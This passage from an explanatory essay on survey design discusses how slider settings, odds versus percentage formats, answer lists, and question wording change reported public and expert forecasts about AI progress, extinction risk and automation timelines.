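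These are good reasons to include a question about votes, but that question can't replace asking respondents directly what they expect. titotal recommends asking for the probability of each scenario first, then adding a question about the panel that researchers can score. A pollster who only wants to know what people believe could leave out the second question, which measures how well they predict experts.

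### The same scenarios with a different question

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios but asked a different question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Respondents estimated, for each scenario, the probability that a panel of experts would choose it most often at the end of 2030. They were asked to consider both their uncertainty about AI and the possibility that experts would disagree.

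| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

This version asked for probabilities, though still about a panel's vote. It also showed respondents the average predictions from the earlier LEAP survey (29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid), which may have anchored their answers. The public's median answers were close to those averages, at 30%, 45% and 19%. Some people may have copied the averages with small changes, but there is no way to tell without a comparison group that didn't see them.

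The earlier figures were also predicted vote shares, while the new question asked for chances of winning. If moderate progress gets 48% of the vote and the others get 30% and 22%, it wins easily, so someone who expects that result should give it a much higher chance of winning than 48%.

LEAP ran a shorter version of the economic survey in February 2026. Its public group gave similar median answers, but individual answers varied much less. The table shows the range of the middle half of the public's answers.

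| | Economic study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20–60% | 20–35% |
| Moderate | 30–55% | 40–55% |
| Rapid | 5–25% | 15–29% |

Karger and colleagues suggest that the two surveys' forecasts may differ because of their samples or timing. If LEAP was still asking for vote shares, that could also explain the narrower ranges, because a person can be nearly sure that one scenario will win and still expect many panelists to vote for the others.

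### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Karger and colleagues also asked for conditional forecasts, which are predictions that assume a particular scenario comes true. Respondents predicted US economic growth overall and then predicted it again under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. A person's average expectation should equal

overall forecast = Σ (probability of a scenario × forecast if it happens).

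For the five years to 2030, the public's median forecasts of annual growth were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.7% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the public's scenario probabilities gives about 2.6%, close to the public's overall forecast of 2.4%. The two don't have to match exactly, because the forecasts are medians across many people.

Individual answers were often less consistent. Someone who forecasts growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios cannot sensibly forecast 5% overall. The researchers checked for such contradictions, asked people to revise their answers and removed some forecasts that remained inconsistent. The published growth results include 261 of the 401 members of the public, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. A survey that asks the public for conditional forecasts therefore needs automatic checks, or it will collect many contradictory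 answers.

Conditional forecasts help show why people disagree. In an invented example from the study's appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, which averages 4.4%. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%, which averages about 2.8%. If the second forecaster accepted the first one's 40%, their average would rise to about 3.8%, so most of the gap comes from the different probabilities the two forecasters give rapid progress. Among the real experts, however, Karger and colleagues found that most disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views about what very capable AI would do to it.

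A conditional forecast can include changes that AI does not cause. In the rapid scenario, the experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of this fall to AI, because the experts expected some decline anyway.

The campaign group could separate belief from preference by asking visitors two questions. The first would ask how likely the monthly income would be if AI did most office work. The second would ask them to assume that AI did most office work and the monthly income existed, and to rate the result. Visitors could then express doubt in their first answer instead of lowering their rating.

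The group would still have to ask about policy directly, because people with similar forecasts can want different policies. The economists and the public forecast almost the same growth to 2030 but wanted different responses to AI. The public supported retraining workers, a universal basic income and a job guarantee, while among the economists 71.8% supported retraining, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee.

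## Sliders, text boxes and buttons

Even when a respondent has already formed an opinion, the on-screen control used to enter it can change the number the researcher receives. The campaign group's website uses a slider, but it could have used an empty text box or a row of buttons. Unlike a text box, a slider has a starting position and a visible end, and it moves past other possible answers along the way. It also lets a visitor choose 63 instead of 64, even if the difference means nothing to them.

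### Where the handle starts

Liu and Conrad (2019), in *Where Should I Start?*, varied the starting position of a slider's handle in four web experiments with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 respondents. On 101-point scales (0 to 100), starting the handle at 25, 50, 75 or 100 led significantly more people to give exactly that answer. The effect occurred at 50 just as it did at the other positions, although designers often start the handle in the middle because that seems neutral. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position made no significant or consistent difference. In a memory experiment by DeSoto, 96 people rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and those who used a slider were also more likely to accept its default of 50.

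An untouched handle is hard to interpret, because the respondent may agree with its position or may have skipped the question. *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?* (Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud, 2015) reports a survey of 3,598 members of a US online panel about car insurance. Respondents got either buttons or a slider whose handle started at the left, in the middle, at the right or outside the scale. The software recorded a slider answer only if the respondent touched the handle, and respondents were told to click it if it was already in the right place. Even so, people whose handle started at the right, which was usually the most favourable answer, left seven or eight of 22 questions blank on average.

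On five-point scales, people using a slider whose handle started in the middle chose the middle answer about 85% less often than people using buttons. When the researchers replaced each missing answer with the handle's starting value, most of the differences between formats shrank or disappeared. Many respondents had probably left the handle in place because it was already on their preferred answer.

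A handle that starts at 50 can therefore produce too many 50s or too few, depending on whether the software counts an untouched handle as an answer. Suppose 300 of the campaign group's 3,000 visitors never touch the slider and the site records 50 for each of them. The published average would still be 34, but the average among the people who answered would be 32.2. The group would also count as neutral 300 visitors who may not have read the question.

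*Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) reports experiments in surveys of 6,343 and 4,124 students at the University of Trento. The slider handle's starting position affected the answers, and smartphone users seemed more sensitive to it. Early results, presented in the conference session *Adapting online surveys for mobile devices 2*, suggested that phone users were more prone to anchoring when the handle started at either end, but the published paper calls the evidence on anchoring inconclusive.

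### Dragging past other answers

A slider and an empty text box differ in several ways, including that only the slider has a starting value. Brucks and Levav (2025), in *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, isolated the effect of movement by comparing sliders with buttons. Both formats offered the same answers in the same places, and both started on a position that did not count as an answer. The main difference was whether people dragged a handle or clicked a button.

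In the first study, 5,426 people answered questions about their personality, moral views, spending and other subjects on scales from 1 to 8. The average answer was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with the buttons, so slider users stayed closer to the starting point on the left. When the slider started on the right, the average was higher with the slider than with the buttons.

Brucks and Levav think that people consider each answer as they drag past it, and that this extra attention makes them more likely to choose it. Several of their other results support this. Slider users gave answers closer to the starting point when they dragged the handle, but not when they clicked directly on their answer. People who dragged also began using the scale sooner than people with buttons, which suggests they were still making up their minds when they started. Eye tracking showed that people who dragged looked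 relatively more at the options on the left.

Across all ten studies, with 22,722 participants, the effect averaged 0.154 standard deviations. If ratings on the campaign group's site have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about four points. The site's slider handle starts in the middle, so it would presumably pull answers towards 50 and make both supporters and opponents look more moderate.

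Some people flick the slider handle straight to one end, a habit that Brucks and Levav call "whipping". Blumberg (2025) reports in *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* that these people already know they want an extreme answer. The handle's starting position probably has more influence on people who work out their answer while dragging, as many may do when they judge a future they have never thought about.

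### A visible end point

Sliders gave lower answers than buttons in the first of these studies, but higher answers than text boxes in Simas's (2024) *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*. Respondents to her YouGov survey rated six groups, such as Democrats and big business, from 0 to 100, and estimated what percentage of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported each of three policies. Slider answers were significantly higher in all but one comparison.

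The two findings are compatible because buttons and sliders both show the whole range, while a text box does not. Thomas and Kyung (2019), in *Slider Scale or Text Box*, argue that people using a text box judge an amount by its distance from the bottom of the range, whereas people using a slider also consider the top. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Hidden Influence of Numerical Formats*, people in simulated auctions, purchases and donations offered 66% more on average with sliders than with text boxes. When bidding started high and went down, however, they offered about 10% more with text boxes.

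Where a slider ends also affects the answers. YouGov's *How do scale ceilings affect “compensation demand” survey responses?* describes an experiment in which people used a slider to say how much money they would want for making a video about their political beliefs. The slider started at $0 and had a randomly chosen maximum. The maximum cut off the highest answers and also shifted others. If the campaign group asked how large a monthly income should be, a slider ending at $2,000 could produce a different average from one ending at $5,000, even among people who want less than $2,000.

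When Simas compared the estimates of policy support with results from a large election survey, the text-box answers were significantly less accurate in six of nine cases. However, a format that raises every answer improves estimates that are too low and worsens those that are too high. Pollsters cannot check which format gives more accurate estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because no survey can supply the true figure.

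Other experiments found that the answer format had little effect on averages. In *Likert, slider, or text?*, 1,546 people reported on their drinking, smoking, personality and health using a slider, a text box or a row of set answers, and the averages differed little. If the three groups were equal in size, a comparison between two of them would still miss an effect of 0.154 standard deviations about 30% of the time. SurveyMonkey, which sells survey software, also found similar averages in its own tests of sliders and other formats. The format may sway people less on their own habits, which they know well, than on the future of AI.

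### More precision than people have

Even someone who knows which number they want may miss it on a slider. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, told people to select a given percentage, such as 32%, as accurately as they could. People typically missed by about 0.5 to 3 percentage points, depending on the design. A label showing the current value gave the greatest precision but slowed people down.

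In another task, people rated shades of grey from white to black. The researchers had spaced the shades evenly, so the answers should have been spread fairly smoothly. On a slider with five tick marks, the middle mark attracted more than 5.5 times as many answers as an even spread would have produced, although the handle did not snap to the marks. Making the marks smaller hardly reduced this clustering, but there was much less of it when the slider had alternating light and dark bands.

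Text boxes encourage round numbers. In Simas's study, slider users gave an average of 11.09 different numbers across 15 questions, while text-box users gave 7.96. This does not prove that slider users had more finely graded opinions, because someone who thinks "about 20" will probably type 20 but may leave a slider at 18 or 23. Maineri and colleagues found that showing the current value on a slider brings back some of the rounding.

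These small errors become more important when researchers ask the same question before and after respondents read something. Suppose a person steadily believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and that each slider answer equals 20 plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error includes missing the intended spot and being unsure which number fits the belief. The standard deviation of the apparent change is then

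√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points.

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 48% of such people will seem to move by at least five points and about 16% by at least ten, although nobody has changed their mind. Increases and decreases cancel out when averaged, so the average change is much more reliable than the share of people who seem to have changed their minds.

Picking out respondents by their first answer can make even the average misleading. Suppose true opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and each answer again has an error of 5. The expected second answer from someone whose first answer was x is

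50 + 15² / (15² + 5²) × (x − 50) = 50 + 0.9 × (x − 50).

People who first answered 20 will average 23 the second time, because error had lowered some of their first answers to 20. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A campaign group that showed these people a video between the two answers could mistake the three-point rise for persuasion.

Sliders can also inflate the average answer for very small probabilities, because they cannot go below zero. If a person believes the probability is 2%, has an error of 5 points, and is recorded as 0 whenever the error would take the answer lower, their recorded answers will average about 3.2%.

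### A poll about AI catastrophe

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran into several of these problems in a poll for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll's four rounds, which included about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest round. Respondents first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They answered with a text box, a slider or buttons that showed ranges.

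Each person then read one of eleven arguments. Ten came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Grace and Young wrote, and the eleventh was a control. Respondents said whether they understood the argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave the probability again.

Before reading an argument, people gave an average probability of 24% and a median of 11%. Answers were substantially lower with buttons. Young suggested that the buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. A pollster who compared button answers from one year with slider answers from the next could therefore report growing fear of AI when only the answer format had changed.

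In the largest round, 20% of people raised their probability after the argument, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Excluding the control, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as the observed 100 to 75 would occur about 7% of the time, so the larger number of increases is weak evidence that the argument persuaded people.

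People with sliders changed their answers much more, in both directions. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to hit the same number again without remembering it, which fits the calculation above. She was more surprised that people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people with text boxes. One button covered everything from 5% to 25%, so a change from 8% to 22% would not have shown up.

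The first round had produced the opposite result. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their probability, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged, though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument, and they came to think these had lowered the probabilities. When they removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, probabilities rose overall. Chance alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7, but Grace and Young ran the two versions in different rounds instead of randomly assigning people to them within one round. Larger experiments on what people read before answering give stronger evidence about such effects.

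The control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but the survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom for raising probabilities and third from the top for being compelling. Grace saw this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell real arguments from noise. One commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* explained the result more simply, saying that the text is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, so a person could find it compelling without thinking it shows any danger.

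The ranking of the other arguments is also uncertain, since each had only about 45 readers if the 500 people were evenly divided. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools, raised probabilities the most. The argument from expert opinion did worst. Commenters pointed out that its example of an expert probability was 5%, which is lower than most respondents' earlier answers. Seeing that number may have lowered their answers even if the argument worried them.

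Grace called the poll "small and scrappy" and warned that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. Some answers were also hard to interpret. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling, then lowered their probability from 26% to 0%. The poll shows that many things can look like persuasion, but its figures are too rough to show how large each effect is.

### What the remedies cost

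Hiding the handle until the respondent clicks on the scale removes the starting position, and clicking also avoids dragging the handle along the scale. However, Liu and Conrad found that scales without an initial handle had few missing answers at 7 and 21 points but relatively more at 101 points. Placing the handle outside the scale takes up space on a phone. It was also the least popular slider in Buskirk and colleagues' study. Among people with a preference, 35% chose it over buttons, compared with 43% to 48% for sliders with other starting positions.

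If the handle is visible, software can require a click before it accepts an answer. This distinguishes a deliberate 50 from a skipped question, but people who already agree with the handle's position have to take an extra action. Requiring a click does not stop the starting position from influencing answers. Buskirk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sellers that required a click, in which people whose handle started on the right still gave more answers on the right. A question that requires a click also needs a "don't know" button, or people with no opinion will have to make up a number.

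Randomising the direction of the scale, so that half the respondents see "very good" on the left, can balance out a bias towards one end in the overall average. It doesn't correct individual answers, and it adds variation that makes real differences harder to detect. Some people will also misread a reversed scale, especially if the numbers run from 1 for good to 5 for bad, because Americans tend to expect a bigger number to be better.

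For before-and-after questions, the most useful remedy is a control group that answers twice but reads something unrelated in between. The researcher subtracts the control group's average change from the other group's. With 500 people and the error of 7.1 points from the example above, the standard error of the average change is 0.32 points if everyone reads the argument. Splitting them into two groups of 250 raises it to 0.63, so restoring the original precision would take 2,000 people. The control text also needs care, because people may try to connect it with the question, as they may have done with the argument about music.

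Researchers can also start the second slider at the person's first answer. Gosney (2024), in *Slider-scale Initiation Point, Post-stimulus*, tested this for the Harris Poll with 11,469 US adults. Participants said how likely they were to shop with a brand, both before and after reading that it would donate 5% of purchases to a non-profit. The average rose by 3.99 points when the second slider started at the first answer and by 3.38 when it started at 0. Gosney concludes that starting at the first answer gives less noisy data, but found neither starting point clearly better overall. Starting at the first answer could also encourage people to leave the handle where it is. Because everyone read about the donation, the experiment cannot show how much of either increase would have happened anyway.

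A coarser scale produces fewer false changes. Buskirk and colleagues asked people about overall satisfaction twice, once with a slider and once with buttons. The two answers matched exactly for 80% of people on a five-point scale and 56% on an 11-point scale. But coarse scales hide real changes within a category and can exaggerate small ones at its edge. If a person's answers vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one button ends at 25%, two of their answers will fall on different buttons about 27% of the time.

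The campaign group could replace its 101-point slider with seven labelled buttons and a "don't know" option, which is enough detail for rating how good or bad a future would be. Probability questions need finer choices at the low end, where the difference between 1% and 5% may matter a lot. If the group has already published a year of slider results, it should first compare the slider and the buttons in a split-ballot experiment, as it would when replacing an outdated scenario.

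## Percentages, odds and dates as anchors

Using a slider instead of a text box can change the probability people report, but the units in the question can change it far more. A pollster can ask for a percentage, for the X in "1 in X", or for the year by which something will happen. Each version shows respondents different numbers before they answer.

### Two answers from the same people

The largest known effect of this kind comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the main event, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The institute also asked 912 college graduates the questions about extinction. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes that survey in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts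 think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

| Median chance by 2100 | Human extinction from any cause | Human extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

When the public answered in percentages, their medians fell between those of the two specialist groups. The institute then asked the same sample a new version of the question, which first listed ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave the odds of each catastrophe as "1 in X".

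The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that compared the cost of AI regulation with expected deaths could reach opposite conclusions from the two surveys.

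The relative size of the risks changed much less. Dividing the median for AI risk by the median for total risk gives 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second. This rough calculation suggests that people have a steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large each danger is.

An earlier survey seems to support the higher figures, but it also asked for percentages, so its results would share any distortion that percentages cause. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, 395 Americans gave median chances of extinction of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. They were fairly confident in their answers, which were also roughly consistent, since a constant risk of 5% per century gives 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. However, people could start from an arbitrary number and still give consistent answers by adjusting it sensibly for each period.

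### Three explanations for the drop

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the two surveys can't show which change lowered the answers. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

One explanation is that percentages raise people's answers. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, and anyone who wants to go lower has to type a decimal. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that people meet percentages in contexts such as elections and odds in contexts such as lotteries, so 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high. The "1 in X" format restricts high answers instead. If X is a whole number, a respondent can't give any probability between 50% and 100%, but can go as far below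 1% as they like.

Another possible explanation is that the rare examples pulled answers down. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger thought these people might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might just have been trying to say that the risk is very low.

That second reading suggests a third explanation, that many respondents have no definite probability in mind. They may write either "2%" or "1 in 30 million" to mean "very unlikely". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalled it, a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she was an optimist and put it at about 15%.

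Research on other risks gives some idea of how the format affects answers without the examples. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, found that estimates given as frequencies were lower on average than those given as percentages. Among people who use avalanche warnings, 54% of those answering in frequencies took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less, compared with 18% of those answering in percentages. The frequency answers also varied more.

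*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* tested how people react to numbers they read, and found that the same risk seemed about 30 percentage points higher when written as "1 in x" than as a percentage. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to express mild concern will choose a larger x. However, the experiment tested no risks below 0.1%, and the difference seemed to be shrinking at that point.

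Both studies suggest that asking for odds lowers the answers, but the effect in each was far smaller than a factor of 600,000. The examples, or respondents' lack of a definite belief, therefore probably explain much of the difference in the tournament's survey. This is a guess, because neither study covered events as rare as 1 in 30 million.

### An experiment that would separate them

A split-ballot experiment could vary the format and the examples independently. The medians in this table are invented.

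| | No examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 30 million |

The tournament's survey compared only the top left cell with the bottom right. With all four cells, a researcher could see that switching to odds divides the answer by 20 without examples and by 600 with them. Adding the examples divides it by 1,000 in the percentage format and by 30,000 in the odds format. In this invented case, each change has a larger effect when combined with the other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the total drop.

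Researchers should compare medians or orders of magnitude instead of ordinary averages. If one person says 10% and another says 1 in 10 million, their average is about 5%. It is still about 5% if the second person says 1 in 1,000, even though that answer is 10,000 times higher.

A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed a similar test. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would see everyday examples as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the everyday examples produced much higher answers than the rare ones, that would show that the listed examples were influencing people's answers.

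The researcher could test whether people have a definite probability in mind by asking some of them the identical question again a few weeks later. People with a settled belief should give roughly the same number, however much the format influences answers. Those without one might give a number that differs by a factor of 100 for no reason, or might pick the lowest example on the list again.

Nobody knows how much the experts' answers would change if they were asked for odds. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had considered views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds version on either group. Even a much smaller effect could matter, because dividing the experts' 3% by 1,000 would give about 1 in 33,000.

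### Practising on risks with known answers

Researchers can't check most forecasts of very rare events. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not happen, so a forecast of 1% will look as accurate as a forecast of one in a billion. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which sets out the institute's research plan, Morris (2023) writes that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The question itself can therefore raise the answer.

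The plan proposed testing whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It also proposed a simpler kind of question, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

Karger tried this during the interview. He asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 50,000, so her error fell from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. The example raised her estimate, whereas the tournament's examples seem to have lowered estimates. Karger stressed that he did not know whether examples help on average.

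He also described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on questions with known answers. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, but he was not sure this would hold up. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AI, because forecasters can use past data to estimate deaths from lightning but have no such data for extinction caused by AI. Karger suggested intermediate questions, such as the chance of dying from lightning in 50 years' time, for which past data are only partly relevant.

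Survey designers can make some improvements before this research is done. A commenter on the plan suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then for a more exact figure, and also showing people what their answers imply. For example, if someone puts the risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the survey could tell them that they attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics and let them revise either number.

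*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving the public the same figure in more than one format and warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. Such figures can also confuse survey respondents who are asked to fill in x, because a larger x means a smaller risk. Someone who is more worried about AI than about war may type the larger number for AI by mistake. A survey website could prevent this by displaying "1 in 1,000, or 0.1%" as soon as the respondent types 1,000.

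### How a list of options suggests what is normal

When respondents choose from a list, the spacing of the options can influence their answers even without any examples. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues showed this in 1985 by asking people how much television they watched a day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% of respondents chose the last one. When they ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half", 38% of respondents reported more than two and a half hours. People seem to assume that the middle of the list describes a typical person and place themselves in relation to it.

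At least one survey about existential catastrophe from AI offered a list of 33 probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle option was 20%. The fine divisions at the bottom let people express small probabilities, but they also suggest that small probabilities are the usual answer. If people with no opinion picked options at random, 42% would choose a figure below 10%. On an evenly spaced list (0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%), only 10% would.

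Evenly spaced options aren't neutral either, because they make 1 in 20 look like the smallest risk worth mentioning. The percentage ranges on the buttons in the AI Impacts poll had the same problem. A researcher can measure the effect by giving half the respondents the list of 33 options and the other half its mirror image, with fourteen options above 90% and a middle option of 80%. If the two groups answer differently, the researcher should publish both results.

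### Asking how likely, or asking when

Questions about timing have a similar problem. Let F(t) be the probability that an event will have happened by year t. A fixed-years question gives the respondent a year, such as 2050, and asks for F(2050). A fixed-probabilities question gives a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year in which F reaches it. Someone with a clear and consistent view would describe the same curve either way.

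In surveys, AI researchers give different forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey, found differences between the two formats in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. The paper averages the two sets of answers to produce a single headline year, which is correct only if the distortions in the two formats cancel out.

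*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Half gave probabilities for fixed years throughout, and half gave years for fixed probabilities. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asked the same about every occupation. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw medians in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

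| AI researchers' median answers in 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, researchers given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance after 20 years. Those given fixed years put the chance at only 30% after 20 years and at 50% after 40. Grace and colleagues found a similar doubling, from 17 years to 34, after fitting a curve to each person's answers. For occupations, the two formats are closer where they can be compared, with a 10% chance after 40 years in one and after 50 years in the other.

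The dates may be earlier because asking when something will be 90% likely implies that it will happen. The fixed-years version doesn't imply this. People who expect an event never to happen also have no good answer to a question about its date, and some type an enormous number. The average number of years until a 50% chance was 1,310 for tasks and about 784,000 for occupations, so a pollster who uses this format has to report medians.

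Fixed probabilities do have the advantage of helping to identify good forecasters. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people predict quantities such as an exchange rate. Some questions fixed the values and asked for probabilities, and others fixed the probabilities and asked for values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. The researchers used a different scoring rule for each format, which may explain part of the gap. The fixed probabilities also confused some people, who gave values that went down when they should have gone up.

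### When "never" is missing

The public has also answered both types of question. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Each person answered in one of the two formats.

| Median answer | Public | AI researchers |
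|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2075 | 2100 |

The researchers gave 70% for 2100 in one format and 90% in the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. The public's gap was at least 30 points, because they gave 60% for 2100 in one format but reached 90% by 2075 in the other.

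The difference reverses for the near future. A straight line between the 10% and 50% answers gives a chance of about 18% by 2034, lower than either group gave when asked about 2034 directly. Asking about fixed years therefore produced a flatter curve, not just a later one. This may be why Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88) when they compared the medians of curves fitted to each person's answers. The medians describe the middle of the curve, but the raw answers differ most at the far end.

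The fixed-probabilities version did not let people answer "never", and the researchers warn that this may have made the dates too early. In another question in the same survey, the public's median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%. At least half of the public therefore saw at most a 75% chance of it ever happening and could not consistently name a year by which it would be 90% likely, but the survey still required them to give one.

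A pollster can avoid this by first asking whether the event will ever happen and then asking only those who say yes for a date, as Fors Connolly and colleagues did in Sweden. If the survey collects probabilities, the pollster would first ask for the chance that the event ever happens. Someone who answers 60% could then give the year by which they think the chance of it having happened reaches 30%, half of their first answer.

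### All tasks or all jobs

The wording of the event affected the AI researchers' forecasts even more than the format did. With both formats combined, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 survey the dates were 2060 and 2164, and in the 2016 survey the gap was also more than 60 years.

The order of these dates is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but mention some differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents predicted the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers,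 and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just given a date for one of the last jobs will probably name a late date for all jobs.

The researchers could test this by asking some respondents the question about all occupations without the questions that come before it. They could also ask some respondents both questions, point out any contradiction, and see which date the respondents change.

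Adamczewski found that people report the result for tasks far more widely than the result for occupations. He prefers to combine the two into a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range conveys the uncertainty better than a single year, but combining the answers doesn't resolve the contradiction between them. All these forecasts date from 2023 and may not reflect what AI researchers expect now.

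Public surveys may differ in the same way without anyone noticing. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about tasks and got a median chance of 54% by 2028, whereas the Swedish survey asked about jobs, and only 28% of respondents expected machines ever to match humans at all of them. The two surveys also differ in country, year and type of answer, so the contrast doesn't show that wording is responsible. But this difference in wording moved the experts' forecasts by decades, so it has to be considered before attributing the contrast to American optimism and Swedish doubt.

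## Question wording and what respondents read first

In April 2023, pollsters asked five groups of Americans whether they supported a pause in AI development, and support ranged from 51% to 69%. More than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems in an open letter. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the idea on 3 April. A few days later, YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment, randomly giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a report for Rethink Priorities, describes a poll of 2,444 adults on Prolific that month.

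| Poll | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
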